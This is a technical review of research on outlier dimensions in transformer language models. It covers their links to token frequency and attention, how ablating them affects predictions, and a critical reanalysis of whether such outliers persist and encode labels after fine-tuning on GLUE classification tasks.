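Puccetti and his co-authors ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and compared each token's frequency in the pre-training data with the size of its values in the outlier dimensions 308 and 381. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions. For dimension 381, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, the same layers where disabling that dimension did the most damage. For dimension 308, it was highest in the first layers, but disabling the dimension did the most damage in the last ones, so dimension 308 must do more than carry information about frequency.

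The outliers are also linked to attention. BERT adds a marker at the start of its input and a separator after each segment, and many of its attention heads put much of their weight on these markers and on punctuation. When the team disabled both outliers, this pattern vanished in the example they plotted from layer 10. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger values in the outlier dimensions generally received more attention, though the relationship weakened or reversed in some early and late layers. The team hypothesizes that this link could explain why classifiers fail without the outliers.

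Both results are correlations, so they also pre-trained three small BERTs from identical starting weights but on differently prepared text:

- **A separator after every sentence.** The model reached 79.6% on MNLI, and disabling its worst outlier cost 12.7 points.
- **About a tenth as many separators.** The model reached 79.2%, and disabling its worst outlier cost 31.8 points.
- **Many common tokens replaced with rare ones.** The model reached 76.8%, and disabling its worst outlier cost only 2.4 points.

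The last result supports the link with frequency, since flattening the distribution almost removed the effect. But replacing the tokens also produced a worse model, and Puccetti and his co-authors acknowledge that this could account for some of the difference. The second result fits poorly with the idea that frequent separators produce the outliers, because the damage grew when there were fewer separators. The researchers suggest that this model had only one harmful outlier and depended on it more.

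The first two models both had their most damaging outlier in dimension 378, which is unlikely to be a coincidence among 512 dimensions. The third had outliers in dimensions 353 and 362. With one run per condition, this only weakly suggests that the starting weights make outliers more likely in certain dimensions and that different pre-training text can override this effect.

### Large coordinates that barely affect predictions

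Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They measured how much each dimension in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet contributes to the cosine similarity of randomly paired tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6% of the similarity. In the last layer, dimension 667 had an average value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

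They then zeroed one dimension at a time in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions often affected the predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

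The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because Kovaleva and her co-authors disabled a dimension in every layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single layer near the end. An outlier that directs attention in layer 5 has already had its effect by layer 12. Disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone does little harm, which fits this explanation. The two teams also selected dimensions differently. In XLNet, Kovaleva and her co-authors looked for the dimensions whose removal did the most damage, and these are not necessarily the ones that dominate cosine similarity.

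The arithmetic of the last layer shows how a huge value can have no effect at all. The model scores each possible next token t by multiplying the final hidden vector c by that token's row u_t in a table of weights called the unembedding matrix:

score of t = c_1·u_t1 + c_2·u_t2 + … + c_d·u_td

The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so an outlier in the last layer affects predictions only if its weights differ between tokens. If a dimension is always 180 and every token has a weight of 0.01 there, it adds 1.8 to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same dimension can dominate cosine similarity, which ignores these weights.

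### A constant push towards common words

In several newer models the weights do differ, and they favour common words. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, a workshop paper from November 2025, Macocco and colleagues gave eight pre-trained models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had them predict the next token. They ranked the absolute values of all last-layer dimensions across all passages, and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. This selects dimensions that are large for most inputs, whether or not they vary. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, unlike BERT's, which recur throughout the model.

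The team then zeroed either the outliers or everything else in the last layer.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, full model | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
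| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, removing the outliers made the predictions less accurate but more varied. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and about 30% of its answers were "the". Predicting common words is a crude strategy, but it is sometimes right, since "the" and "a" alone are the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages.

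A token's score is a sum over dimensions, so the team could calculate how much of it came from the outliers. In Pythia, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to the scores of their favoured tokens as the other 5,084 dimensions together. The outliers behave like a constant term in the scores. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", rightly or wrongly, they added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicted a favoured token. On its own, an advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150. Pythia still predicted "States" because the other dimensions added even more to its score.

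This seems to conflict with the results for BERT, which predicted common tokens more often, not less, after Puccetti and his co-authors disabled its outliers. Macocco and his co-authors point to differences in the type of model and in how the outliers were selected. Where the outliers are ablated probably matters too. Zeroing an outlier dimension in the last layer removes one term from the scores and leaves the rest of the computation intact. Disabling outliers throughout BERT disrupts how it processes context, and a model that can no longer use context may well predict common words instead.

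OPT, Gemma and StableLM don't fit this account. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and removing them makes little difference to accuracy. StableLM's outliers clearly matter, but removing them reduces the number of distinct predictions instead of increasing it. Last-layer outliers can therefore serve a different function or do very little.

The team also looked for parameters that could produce the outliers. They broke the last feed-forward layer's output matrix into its dominant directions and marked the dimensions where each direction has an extreme entry. In Pythia, 25 of the 43 dimensions marked in the second direction were outliers, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. In its final LayerNorm, 16 of the 52 extreme gains and 20 of the 39 extreme shifts were at outlier dimensions. In Llama and OPT, only the feed-forward matrix showed this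 overlap, while in StableLM it was clearest in the gains. The team didn't test whether altering these parameters removes the outliers, so the overlap is only suggestive evidence of a source.

Pythia's published checkpoints show when the outliers appeared and when they started to matter.

| Training step | Outliers | Of these, outliers at the end | Accuracy, full model | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
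| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, the model already predicted common words too often, yet it had only one outlier. It must have learned the preference by other means and moved it to the outliers later. By step 4,000 it had many outliers but did not yet depend on them much. Removing them worsened its performance by only 0.4 points, compared with 8.7 at the end of training.

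These outliers also settled much later than the massive activations in the smaller Pythia model, whose final top three were in place by about step 4,000. Between steps 64,000 and 143,000, Pythia kept 18 of its 21 outliers and gained 18 new ones, a recall of 0.86 but a Jaccard overlap of only 0.46. The task didn't change during this period, so new last-layer outliers can appear without a new task, though fine-tuning is usually far shorter than this stretch of pre-training.

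### What a sentence classifier changes

Fine-tuning a sentence classifier usually replaces the unembedding matrix with a much smaller one that has a row of weights for each class. This removes the weights through which the outliers favoured "the". Suppose an outlier still has a value of 10 for every review, and its new weights are 0.3 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". It then raises the score for "positive" by 2 relative to "negative" on every review. A bias term could do the same, and this constant shift doesn't help the classifier tell the reviews apart.

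A last-layer outlier of this kind that survives in a classifier has therefore lost its original use, though it may have gained a new one. A new use would require its value to differ between positive and negative reviews. This is a prediction from the mechanism that Macocco and his co-authors found, as they didn't test classifiers. It doesn't apply to models such as OPT and Gemma, whose outliers never had the original use.

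It also does not apply to BERT's dimensions 308 and 381. BERT's film-review classifier no longer predicts words, yet it loses 20.8 points without these dimensions. The loss fits the evidence that they influence attention in earlier layers, since a classifier still relies on attention. A generative model that answers by writing the word "positive" is another exception, because it keeps its unembedding matrix and therefore the push towards common words.

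Macocco and his co-authors use a median test to find outlier dimensions, while Rudman and his co-authors apply a variance test to classifiers. The two tests can pick out different dimensions, so the teams' lists can't be compared directly.

### What zeroing can show

Zeroing an outlier changes the model's activations much more than zeroing an ordinary dimension does. For XLNet's dimension 667, it is a change of about 180. Later layers were trained with the outlier at its usual values, so zeroing it can put the model in a state it never encountered. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such departures are common across many kinds of intervention and can be harmless or seriously misleading.

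BERT's parameters illustrate the problem. Although dimension 381 is an outlier, its gains are among the ten smallest in every layer. In layer 11, the output at that position is

0.185 × (standardised value) + 1.234

The constant 1.234 is the same for every token. Disabling the dimension removes this constant as well as the part that depends on the input. If later layers depend on the constant, accuracy can fall even if the dimension carried no information about the sentence. Massive activations are a clear example, since models still work when these activations are replaced with their averages but not when they are set to zero.

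*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) offers a way to separate the two effects. It replaces a value with the constant that gives the model its lowest possible loss, rather than with zero. Any constant removes all information about the current input, so any extra damage from using zero comes from feeding the model a misleading value. Suppose zeroing an outlier did 20 points of damage and using the best constant did 3. At least 17 of the 20 points would then come from the choice of zero. The remaining 3 would be an upper estimate of the damage from lost information, because even the best constant can mislead a model somewhat.

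The average is an easier replacement to calculate, but it doesn't always do less damage. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing a unit's activity with zero was significantly less damaging than replacing it with the average. Zero is probably a common value for many units in those networks, but it is rare for an outlier that is large on nearly every input.

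Zeroing can also make a component look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four instruction-tuned models classify statements as true or false. They gradually weakened the neurons that contributed most to the classification and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 normally counteracted the signal from these neurons, and this effect shrank in proportion to the signal. Removing such a signal completely therefore also removes some of what counteracts it, so the output changes less than the signal's own contribution would suggest.

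Zeroing the outliers in the last layer avoids these complications because no later layer has to process the altered vector, so the accuracy Macocco and his co-authors measured is exactly what the remaining dimensions produce. But those dimensions had learned to offset the outliers' push towards common words, and they keep doing so when the outliers are gone, so Pythia predicted common words too rarely. Some of the 8.7 points it lost must come from this overcorrection, which would not occur in a model that had never developed the outliers.

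*BERT Busters* reports that removing the outliers after fine-tuning lowers the STS-B score by 44.1 points, while removing them before fine-tuning lowers it by 1.6. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) notes that removing part of a trained model measures how sensitive that model is to the loss, not how well a model trained without the part could do. Zeroing an outlier after fine-tuning can therefore show that the fine-tuned model depends on it, but not that the task requires one.

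Researchers could test whether a surviving outlier dimension has taken on a new use by replacing its value with its average over the classifier's inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the classifier needs at most a constant from that dimension. If accuracy falls, the variation around the average may carry information about the labels.

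## Eight small models fine-tuned on five classification tasks

Rudman and colleagues claimed at the EMNLP conference in December 2023 that outliers persist whatever a model is fine-tuned for. Their evidence is strong for GPT-2, but their figures for the smaller Pythia models contradict the claim. In five of the eight models, nearly all the outliers they found after fine-tuning were new.

### The experiment

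Four of the models are encoders, which read a whole passage at once: BERT, ALBERT (which uses the same weights in every layer), DistilBERT (a compressed BERT with half as many layers) and RoBERTa. The other four are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it: GPT-2 and the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, Pythia-410M has 1,024, and the other six models have 768.

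The team fine-tuned every model on five tasks from GLUE, each with two possible answers. They used four random seeds per task, for 20 runs per model and 160 in all.

| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Validation examples | Training steps for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 872 | about 6,300 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 5,463 | about 9,800 |
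| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 277 | 234 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | 408 | about 345 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 40,430 | about 34,000 |

They tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for each model on QNLI, then used the same settings for the other four tasks. They left out CoLA, the grammaticality task, because earlier work had found it very sensitive to such settings. The learning rate was 0.00003 for BERT and 0.00001 for the rest, and runs lasted two to five epochs.

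After each run, the team took one last-layer vector per validation example and applied their threshold of 5 times the average variance. They don't say which token the vector came from. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023), a companion study, used the marker at the start of the input for BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and the team probably did the same here. For decoders, the usual choice is the last token, because only it can draw on the whole text.

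RTE and MRPC have fewer validation examples than most of these models have dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff warn that samples this small distort measures of how evenly variance is spread over all directions. Estimates of a single dimension's variance are noisy, though not biased in this way. With 277 examples and roughly bell-shaped values, the standard error is about 9%, so a dimension whose true variance is 4.8 times the average could easily qualify as an outlier in one run and not in another.

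### Counts and variances before and after

The counts below pool all five tasks, and the fine-tuned counts also pool all four seeds. The pre-trained model is the same for every seed, so its count draws on only five sets of sentences, and the fine-tuned counts therefore have more chances to include an outlier. The fourth column is the fine-tuned count minus the pre-trained count, which is the minimum number of new outliers. The variances are averages for the principal outlier dimension.

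| Model | Outliers before | Outliers after, pooled | New, at least | Top variance before | Top variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 60 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 57 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 22 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 60 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 2 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 0 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
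| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 118 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning increases both the number of outliers and the top variance, and that the trend is strongest for the encoders, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. The two larger Pythia models don't fit. Their top variance fell by about 70% and 47%, and the number of outliers in Pythia-160M fell as well. The discussion in the main text also describes the Pythia models as having far fewer outliers than the encoders, although the appendix gives Pythia-410M the longest list of all. (The text and the appendix disagree slightly about DistilBERT too, with 24 outliers in one and 25 in the other.)

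Pythia-410M's accuracies suggest one reason its list of outlier dimensions is so long. Its averages on the five tasks are 94.53%, 91.41%, 71.88%, 79.68% and 85.94%, all within a hundredth of a percentage point of a multiple of 1/128. The full validation sets would not produce this pattern, but scoring the model on 128 examples per task would, as would scoring it on 32 examples with each of four seeds. If the variances came from samples that small, their standard errors would be at least 12%, and more borderline dimensions would pass the threshold by chance in at least one run. The count of 129 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created over a hundred outliers.

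### Which of the old outliers survived

GPT-2 is the best case for persistence. The three dimensions with the highest variance before fine-tuning were still outliers afterwards. Rudman and colleagues don't report what happened to the other three, so the recall of the pooled list is between 0.5, if only the top three survived, and 1, if all six did. Its Jaccard overlap with the original list is between 0.27 and 0.75. GPT-2's list may also be short partly because its principal outlier dimension raises the threshold for the others.

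The surviving dimensions in GPT-2 also rose in variance, but their means moved closer to zero. The principal outlier dimension's variance rose from 619 to 3,512, so its standard deviation went from about 25 to about 59. Before fine-tuning, these dimensions were far from zero on nearly every sentence, but afterwards their values varied much more between sentences. A test based on typical size, such as the one Macocco and colleagues use, could therefore show GPT-2's outliers weakening in the same runs where the variance test shows them getting stronger.

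Some dimensions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa qualified in all 20 runs, whatever the task or seed. RoBERTa's top variance of 13.45 after fine-tuning adds 13.45 / 768 ≈ 0.0175 to the average, which puts the threshold at 0.088 or higher. The most variable dimension of the pre-trained model had a variance of only 0.02, so in a typical run any original outlier that still qualified must have more than tripled its variance. Large inherited gains don't by themselves explain this growth.

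The claim fails for the Pythia models. Pythia-160M had 35 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, and only 27 dimensions qualified afterwards in at least one of its 20 runs. At least 8 of the original 35 therefore never qualified again, on any task or with any seed. The recall of the list pooled across runs is at most 0.77, and no single run can have higher recall.

No dimension of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M has an occurrence rate above 70%, so every dimension, including every original outlier, failed to qualify as an outlier in at least 6 of the 20 runs. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the exact outliers of pre-training persist regardless of task or seed. Differences in the tasks' text may partly explain the low rates, because a dimension that stood out only on QQP's questions before fine-tuning would be expected to qualify in only about 4 of the 20 runs afterwards.

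Part of it may also come from runs in which the model hardly learned anything. Pythia-70M reached 55.1% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, and 70.7% on MRPC, where always giving the more common answer would score 68.4%. A dimension would have an occurrence rate of 60% if it qualified in all 12 runs on the other three tasks and in none on these two, or if it qualified in 12 runs scattered over all five tasks. Survival would depend on the task in the first case and on the seed in the second, but the published rates can't distinguish them.

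### The arrival of new outliers

Most of the high-variance dimensions in the fine-tuned encoders arose from fine-tuning, and relatively few were outliers that survived from pre-training.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, had already found something similar by another method. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to rate the similarity of two sentences, then looked at principal directions, which can combine many dimensions. They removed the 12 most dominant directions from each model and scored how evenly the vectors spread across the remaining ones. The score is 1 when the vectors spread equally in all directions and close to 0 when a few directions dominate.

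| Model | Score before fine-tuning, 12 directions removed | Score after fine-tuning, 12 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Removing 12 directions left variance fairly even in the pre-trained models but not in the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning must have stretched additional directions. This supports the claim that the two encoders gained new high-variance structure, but it doesn't confirm how many new outlier dimensions they gained, because one stretched direction can raise the variance of dozens of dimensions. *Shrink the longest* (2025) attributes part of the growing unevenness in BERT and RoBERTa to one such direction, which separates the two classes.

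Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that, in most layers of the fine-tuned models, the start marker's vectors were much less evenly spread than those of tokens in general. If the persistence study used the start marker for its encoders, it measured the vectors that changed most. Averaging over all of a sentence's tokens might have produced fewer new outliers.

The way these encoders were pre-trained may explain why their top variances started so low. In BERT's pre-training, the start marker is used to help judge whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's developers dropped that task, as did Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. ALBERT's developers replaced it with a harder one, judging whether two passages are in the right order. Before fine-tuning, the top variance was lowest in the two models trained without such a task (0.02 for RoBERTa and 0.04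 for DistilBERT), higher in BERT (0.10) and highest in ALBERT (3.74). If the marker's vector has never had to represent the whole sentence, it need not differ much between sentences. Once a classifier reads it, it has to differ, and the variance rises from almost nothing. Four models are too few to establish this, but if it is right, the variance in the encoders rose sharply partly because the start marker had little or no use before fine-tuning.

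### BERT and DistilBERT share their commonest outliers

The same four dimensions qualified as outliers most often in BERT's 20 runs and in DistilBERT's. Rudman and colleagues take this as a sign that outliers persist even through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one.

DistilBERT could have acquired the positions of BERT's outliers in two ways. Sanh and colleagues initialised it by copying every second layer of BERT, then trained it partly on the cosine similarity between its hidden vectors and BERT's. Because large coordinates weigh heavily in that measure, training would have penalised a model that lacked BERT's outliers or had them in other dimensions. Matching positions would be surprising in models without shared weights. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* reports that a RoBERTa trained from scratch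 usually had its largest values in dimension 81, whereas the published RoBERTa has its outliers in dimensions 77 and 588.

Sanh and colleagues also trained one student from random weights, which scored 3.69 points lower on average on GLUE, and another without the cosine term, which scored 1.46 points lower. Comparing the outlier positions in these two students with BERT's would show whether a student gets its positions from the copied weights or from the cosine term.

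Before fine-tuning, BERT had only two outliers and DistilBERT three, so at least two of the four they share after fine-tuning must have become outliers in BERT during the process, and at least one in DistilBERT. The positions of these new outliers were not random, since they recur across runs and are also prominent in the other model. Inherited weights seem to influence which ordinary dimensions fine-tuning enlarges, as well as which old outliers it leaves in place. The same few dimensions may be the easiest to enlarge whatever the task, so their recurrence across tasks is weaker evidence than it looks for the team's further conclusion that different tasks lead a model to learn highly similar low-dimensional subspaces.

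### Missing measurements and the limits of the sample

Rudman and colleagues don't report the overlap between the outliers before and after each run, which is the most direct measure of persistence. They also leave out the number of outliers per run and the average variance over all dimensions. Without that average, readers can't calculate how far above the threshold a surviving dimension was. For example, the top variance in Pythia-160M fell from 32.71 to 9.85, which could mean that the principal outlier dimension stands out less, or that every dimension's variance shrank by the same factor. The SST-2 diagrams can't be used to tell which happened, because they show each dimension's average value rather than its variance.

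The results are pooled across tasks. A breakdown by task would have been particularly useful because GPT-2 trains about 146 times longer on QQP than on RTE. Comparing the two tasks would have tested whether outliers survive only because training is short, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

The team also measured each model only before and after training. Intermediate checkpoints would show whether the new outliers appear in the first few hundred steps or build up slowly, and whether dimensions that are outliers both before and after training remain outliers throughout. The code is public and the models are small, so another group could easily collect all of these numbers.

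The researchers acknowledge that they tested only tasks with two possible answers, and that nobody had yet studied how outlier dimensions change when a model learns to answer questions or generate text. A model may have to express many different answers in those tasks, so fine-tuning might not spread its vectors along one line between two classes.

The other limit they state is model size. They expect outliers to matter in larger models too, because outliers persist in GPT-2 and most of the largest language models are also decoders. But three of their four decoders are Pythia models, where persistence was weakest, so this argument depends on GPT-2 alone. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia has outliers, but Macocco and colleagues did not fine-tune it. More direct support came in 2025, when An and colleagues found that extreme values in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral 7B kept largely the same positions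 and sizes in the versions trained to follow instructions.

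## Classifying sentences from a single dimension

Rudman and colleagues also tried to predict each sentence's label by applying a simple threshold to the value of one outlier dimension in the fine-tuned model's last layer. This worked nearly as well as the full classifier in GPT-2 but was often much worse in BERT and RoBERTa, where a different single dimension usually worked. They concluded that some models adapt their persistent outliers to store knowledge of the task. The results fit that conclusion, but part of the pattern would appear whenever fine-tuning pushes two classes apart, because separating them raises variance.

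### The threshold rule

After each fine-tuning run, the team followed these steps:

1. Record the vectors of 500 training sentences and find the principal outlier dimension, ρ.
2. Calculate the mean value of that dimension, μ.
3. Try every offset ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, and label each training sentence with the rule below.
4. Reverse the inequality if the rule is wrong more often than right.
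5. Apply the most accurate version to the validation sentences.

label = 1 if x_ρ > μ + ε, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the principal outlier dimension has a mean of 20 and the search settles on an offset of −6.5. The threshold is then 13.5. If a review has a value of 71 in that dimension, the rule labels it 1, for positive. If it has a value of −38, the rule labels it 0, for negative. The other 767 numbers in GPT-2's vector make no difference. (All the values in this example are invented.)

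There are 201 offsets and two directions, so the search chooses among only 402 rules. That is too few to memorise 500 labels, so a high score must come from the dimension itself.

### One dimension against the full model

Each cell gives the accuracy of the full model and then of the principal outlier dimension alone, in percent, averaged over four seeds.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
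|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.77 / 91.69 | 87.80 / 85.90 | 61.64 / 59.74 | 78.92 / 74.08 | 89.38 / 86.91 |
| ALBERT | 91.90 / 84.32 | 91.28 / 88.16 | 66.70 / 63.09 | 87.01 / 79.72 | 90.01 / 85.37 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25 / 86.64 | 85.41 / 82.87 | 61.82 / 50.00 | 74.69 / 68.26 | 89.12 / 85.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 94.53 / 92.19 | 91.41 / 91.41 | 71.88 / 47.66 | 79.68 / 63.28 | 85.94 / 80.47 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30 / 72.62 | 80.14 / 62.93 | 55.14 / 53.97 | 70.71 / 68.75 | 86.88 / 70.93 |
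| BERT | 91.86 / 77.58 | 90.11 / 69.69 | 61.01 / 55.60 | 84.80 / 76.04 | 90.13 / 68.27 |
| DistilBERT | 90.14 / 54.39 | 86.48 / 66.12 | 55.14 / 52.44 | 81.56 / 75.06 | 89.12 / 71.70 |
| RoBERTa | 94.35 / 63.85 | 92.78 / 59.69 | 76.56 / 70.31 | 86.15 / 80.70 | 90.99 / 81.53 |

The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, according to Hugging Face's *GLUE* data card, so GPT-2's gap of 0.08 points amounts to less than one sentence per run. Pythia-410M's tie on QNLI is less precise, because each score may rest on only 128 predictions, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points. RoBERTa loses 33 points on QNLI, more than a third of its accuracy.

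Rudman and colleagues conclude that the principal outlier holds enough task knowledge in GPT-2, ALBERT and the two larger Pythia models, but not in the other four. They also warn against generalising from one model to the rest. The two groups are not sharply separated, though. Pythia-410M loses 11.4% of the full model's accuracy on average, while Pythia-70M, in the second group, loses 12.6%.

This measure also flatters a dimension on tasks where the full model does poorly. Pythia-70M loses only 2.1% on RTE, but the full model scores 55.14% there, when always giving the more common answer would score 52.7%. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over that baseline:

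share kept = (one dimension − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline accuracy is 68.38% on MRPC, 63.2% on QQP, 50.9% on SST-2 and about 50% on QNLI. On MRPC, GPT-2 scores 78.92% with all its dimensions and 74.08% with one. This is a relative drop of only about 6%, but the single dimension keeps just 54% of the gain over the baseline.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
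| GPT-2 | 99.8% | 95% | 79% | 54% | 91% |
| ALBERT | 82% | 92% | 74% | 61% | 83% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 93% | none | none | 87% |
| BERT | 65% | 49% | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 23% | 74% | 69% | 66% |

GPT-2 still does best overall, but RoBERTa's principal outlier retains a larger share than GPT-2's on MRPC, and Pythia-160M's retains nothing on two tasks. Whether the principal outlier encodes the label therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

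The team then applied the rule to every dimension. BERT's fifth-largest outlier reached 89.66% accuracy on QNLI, within half a point of the full model, while its largest reached 69.69%. RoBERTa's best dimension came within a point of the full model on the same task. For most models and tasks, dimensions with higher variance classified more accurately. The exceptions were mostly on RTE and MRPC, where several of the models had learned little.

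### Separating the classes creates variance

The link between variance and accuracy has a simple mathematical explanation, which Rudman and colleagues don't discuss. Let p be the share of sentences with label 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be a dimension's mean values for the two classes. If its variances within the classes are s₁² and s₀², its total variance is

variance = p·s₁² + (1 − p)·s₀² + p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)²

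The last term is the variance due to the gap between the class means. The overall mean is (1 − p) times the gap away from m₁ and p times the gap away from m₀. Squaring these distances and averaging them, weighted by class size, gives p(1 − p) times the squared gap.

Consider a dimension whose values are normally distributed with a variance of 1 within each of two equally common classes. Moving the class means further apart increases both the dimension's overall variance and the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the means.

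| Gap between class means | Total variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 5 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 10 | 99.9% |

If the average variance of all dimensions stays near 1, a dimension with a gap of 4 passes the threshold of 5 times the average. It becomes an outlier because it separates the labels, regardless of its role before fine-tuning. This could explain many of the new outliers in the fine-tuned encoders and why outliers tend to classify well.

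Direct evidence shows that fine-tuning widens such gaps. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and measured the distances between the groups of vectors for different labels. In BERT-base, every label's group ended up further from its nearest neighbour. The groups moved in different directions and by different amounts, so fine-tuning did more than enlarge the whole space.

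*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked BERT-base on two classification tasks and found no strong sign that the values within a class shrink to a point during ordinary fine-tuning. The first two terms of the formula therefore still matter.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-2's variance the labels account for. If the two classes are balanced and bell-shaped, an accuracy of 91.69% implies a gap of about 2.8 standard deviations between the class means, and about 66% of the variance would come from that gap. If the sentences instead form two tight clusters, with the misclassified ones in the wrong cluster, the figure is 70%. GPT-2's top variance rose from 619 to 3,512 after fine-tuning. Two-thirds of 3,512 is about 2,300, which would account for most of the rise. The true share is probably smaller, because those variances are averages over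 all five tasks and GPT-2 was less accurate on the other four.

BERT's principal outlier fits this explanation less well. Its accuracy of 69.69% on QNLI implies that only about a fifth of its variance comes from the gap between the classes, so something else must have caused most of its increase. Alternatively, the dimension may have separated the classes in only some runs, which an average over four seeds would hide.

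Class separation also cannot explain the outliers that existed before fine-tuning, when there were no labelled classes to separate. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) examined 14 pre-trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and found that, in all but one, differences between contexts for the same token accounted for 79% to 91% of the total variance.

The formula also doesn't determine which dimension has the gap. In GPT-2 it was probably one that was already an outlier before fine-tuning, since the three largest outliers survived. This is the best support for the authors' interpretation, but it may have a simpler explanation. A classifier's score is a weighted sum of the dimensions, so changing a weight by 0.01 changes the score by 0.6 if the dimension has a value of 60, but by only 0.005 if it has a value of 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam change most weights by similar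 amounts, so early in training the large dimensions have the most influence on the score. A dimension that became large by accident could therefore be easy to use for encoding a label.

The threshold search may strengthen the correlation between variance and accuracy. An offset step of 0.5 is small enough for GPT-2's principal outlier, which has a standard deviation of about 59. But for a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest thresholds on either side of the mean are five standard deviations away, so the only useful threshold is the mean itself. That does little harm when the classes are balanced, as on QNLI, but it can lower accuracy on MRPC and QQP. Scaling the offsets to each dimension's standard deviation would remove this disadvantage.

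### Whether the label was there before

Rudman and colleagues applied their rule only to fine-tuned models, so a high score can't show whether an outlier dimension already distinguished positive from negative reviews or came to do so during fine-tuning. Applying the rule to the pre-trained models, with the same sentences and dimensions, would have answered this with little extra work.

For BERT, other experiments suggest that fine-tuning added most of the information. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) froze BERT's pre-trained layers and trained a two-layer classifier on the final vector. It scored 78.4% on SST-2 and 69.1% on QNLI. The best single dimension of Rudman and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT scored 91.37% and 89.66%, so one dimension after fine-tuning classified more accurately than the whole vector did before it. However, the two studies used different test sentences,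 and the result for a frozen model depends on the training setup. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* reports 88.81% and 81.61% for BERT with its encoder frozen but its input embeddings free to change, which is closer to the single dimension's scores but still lower.

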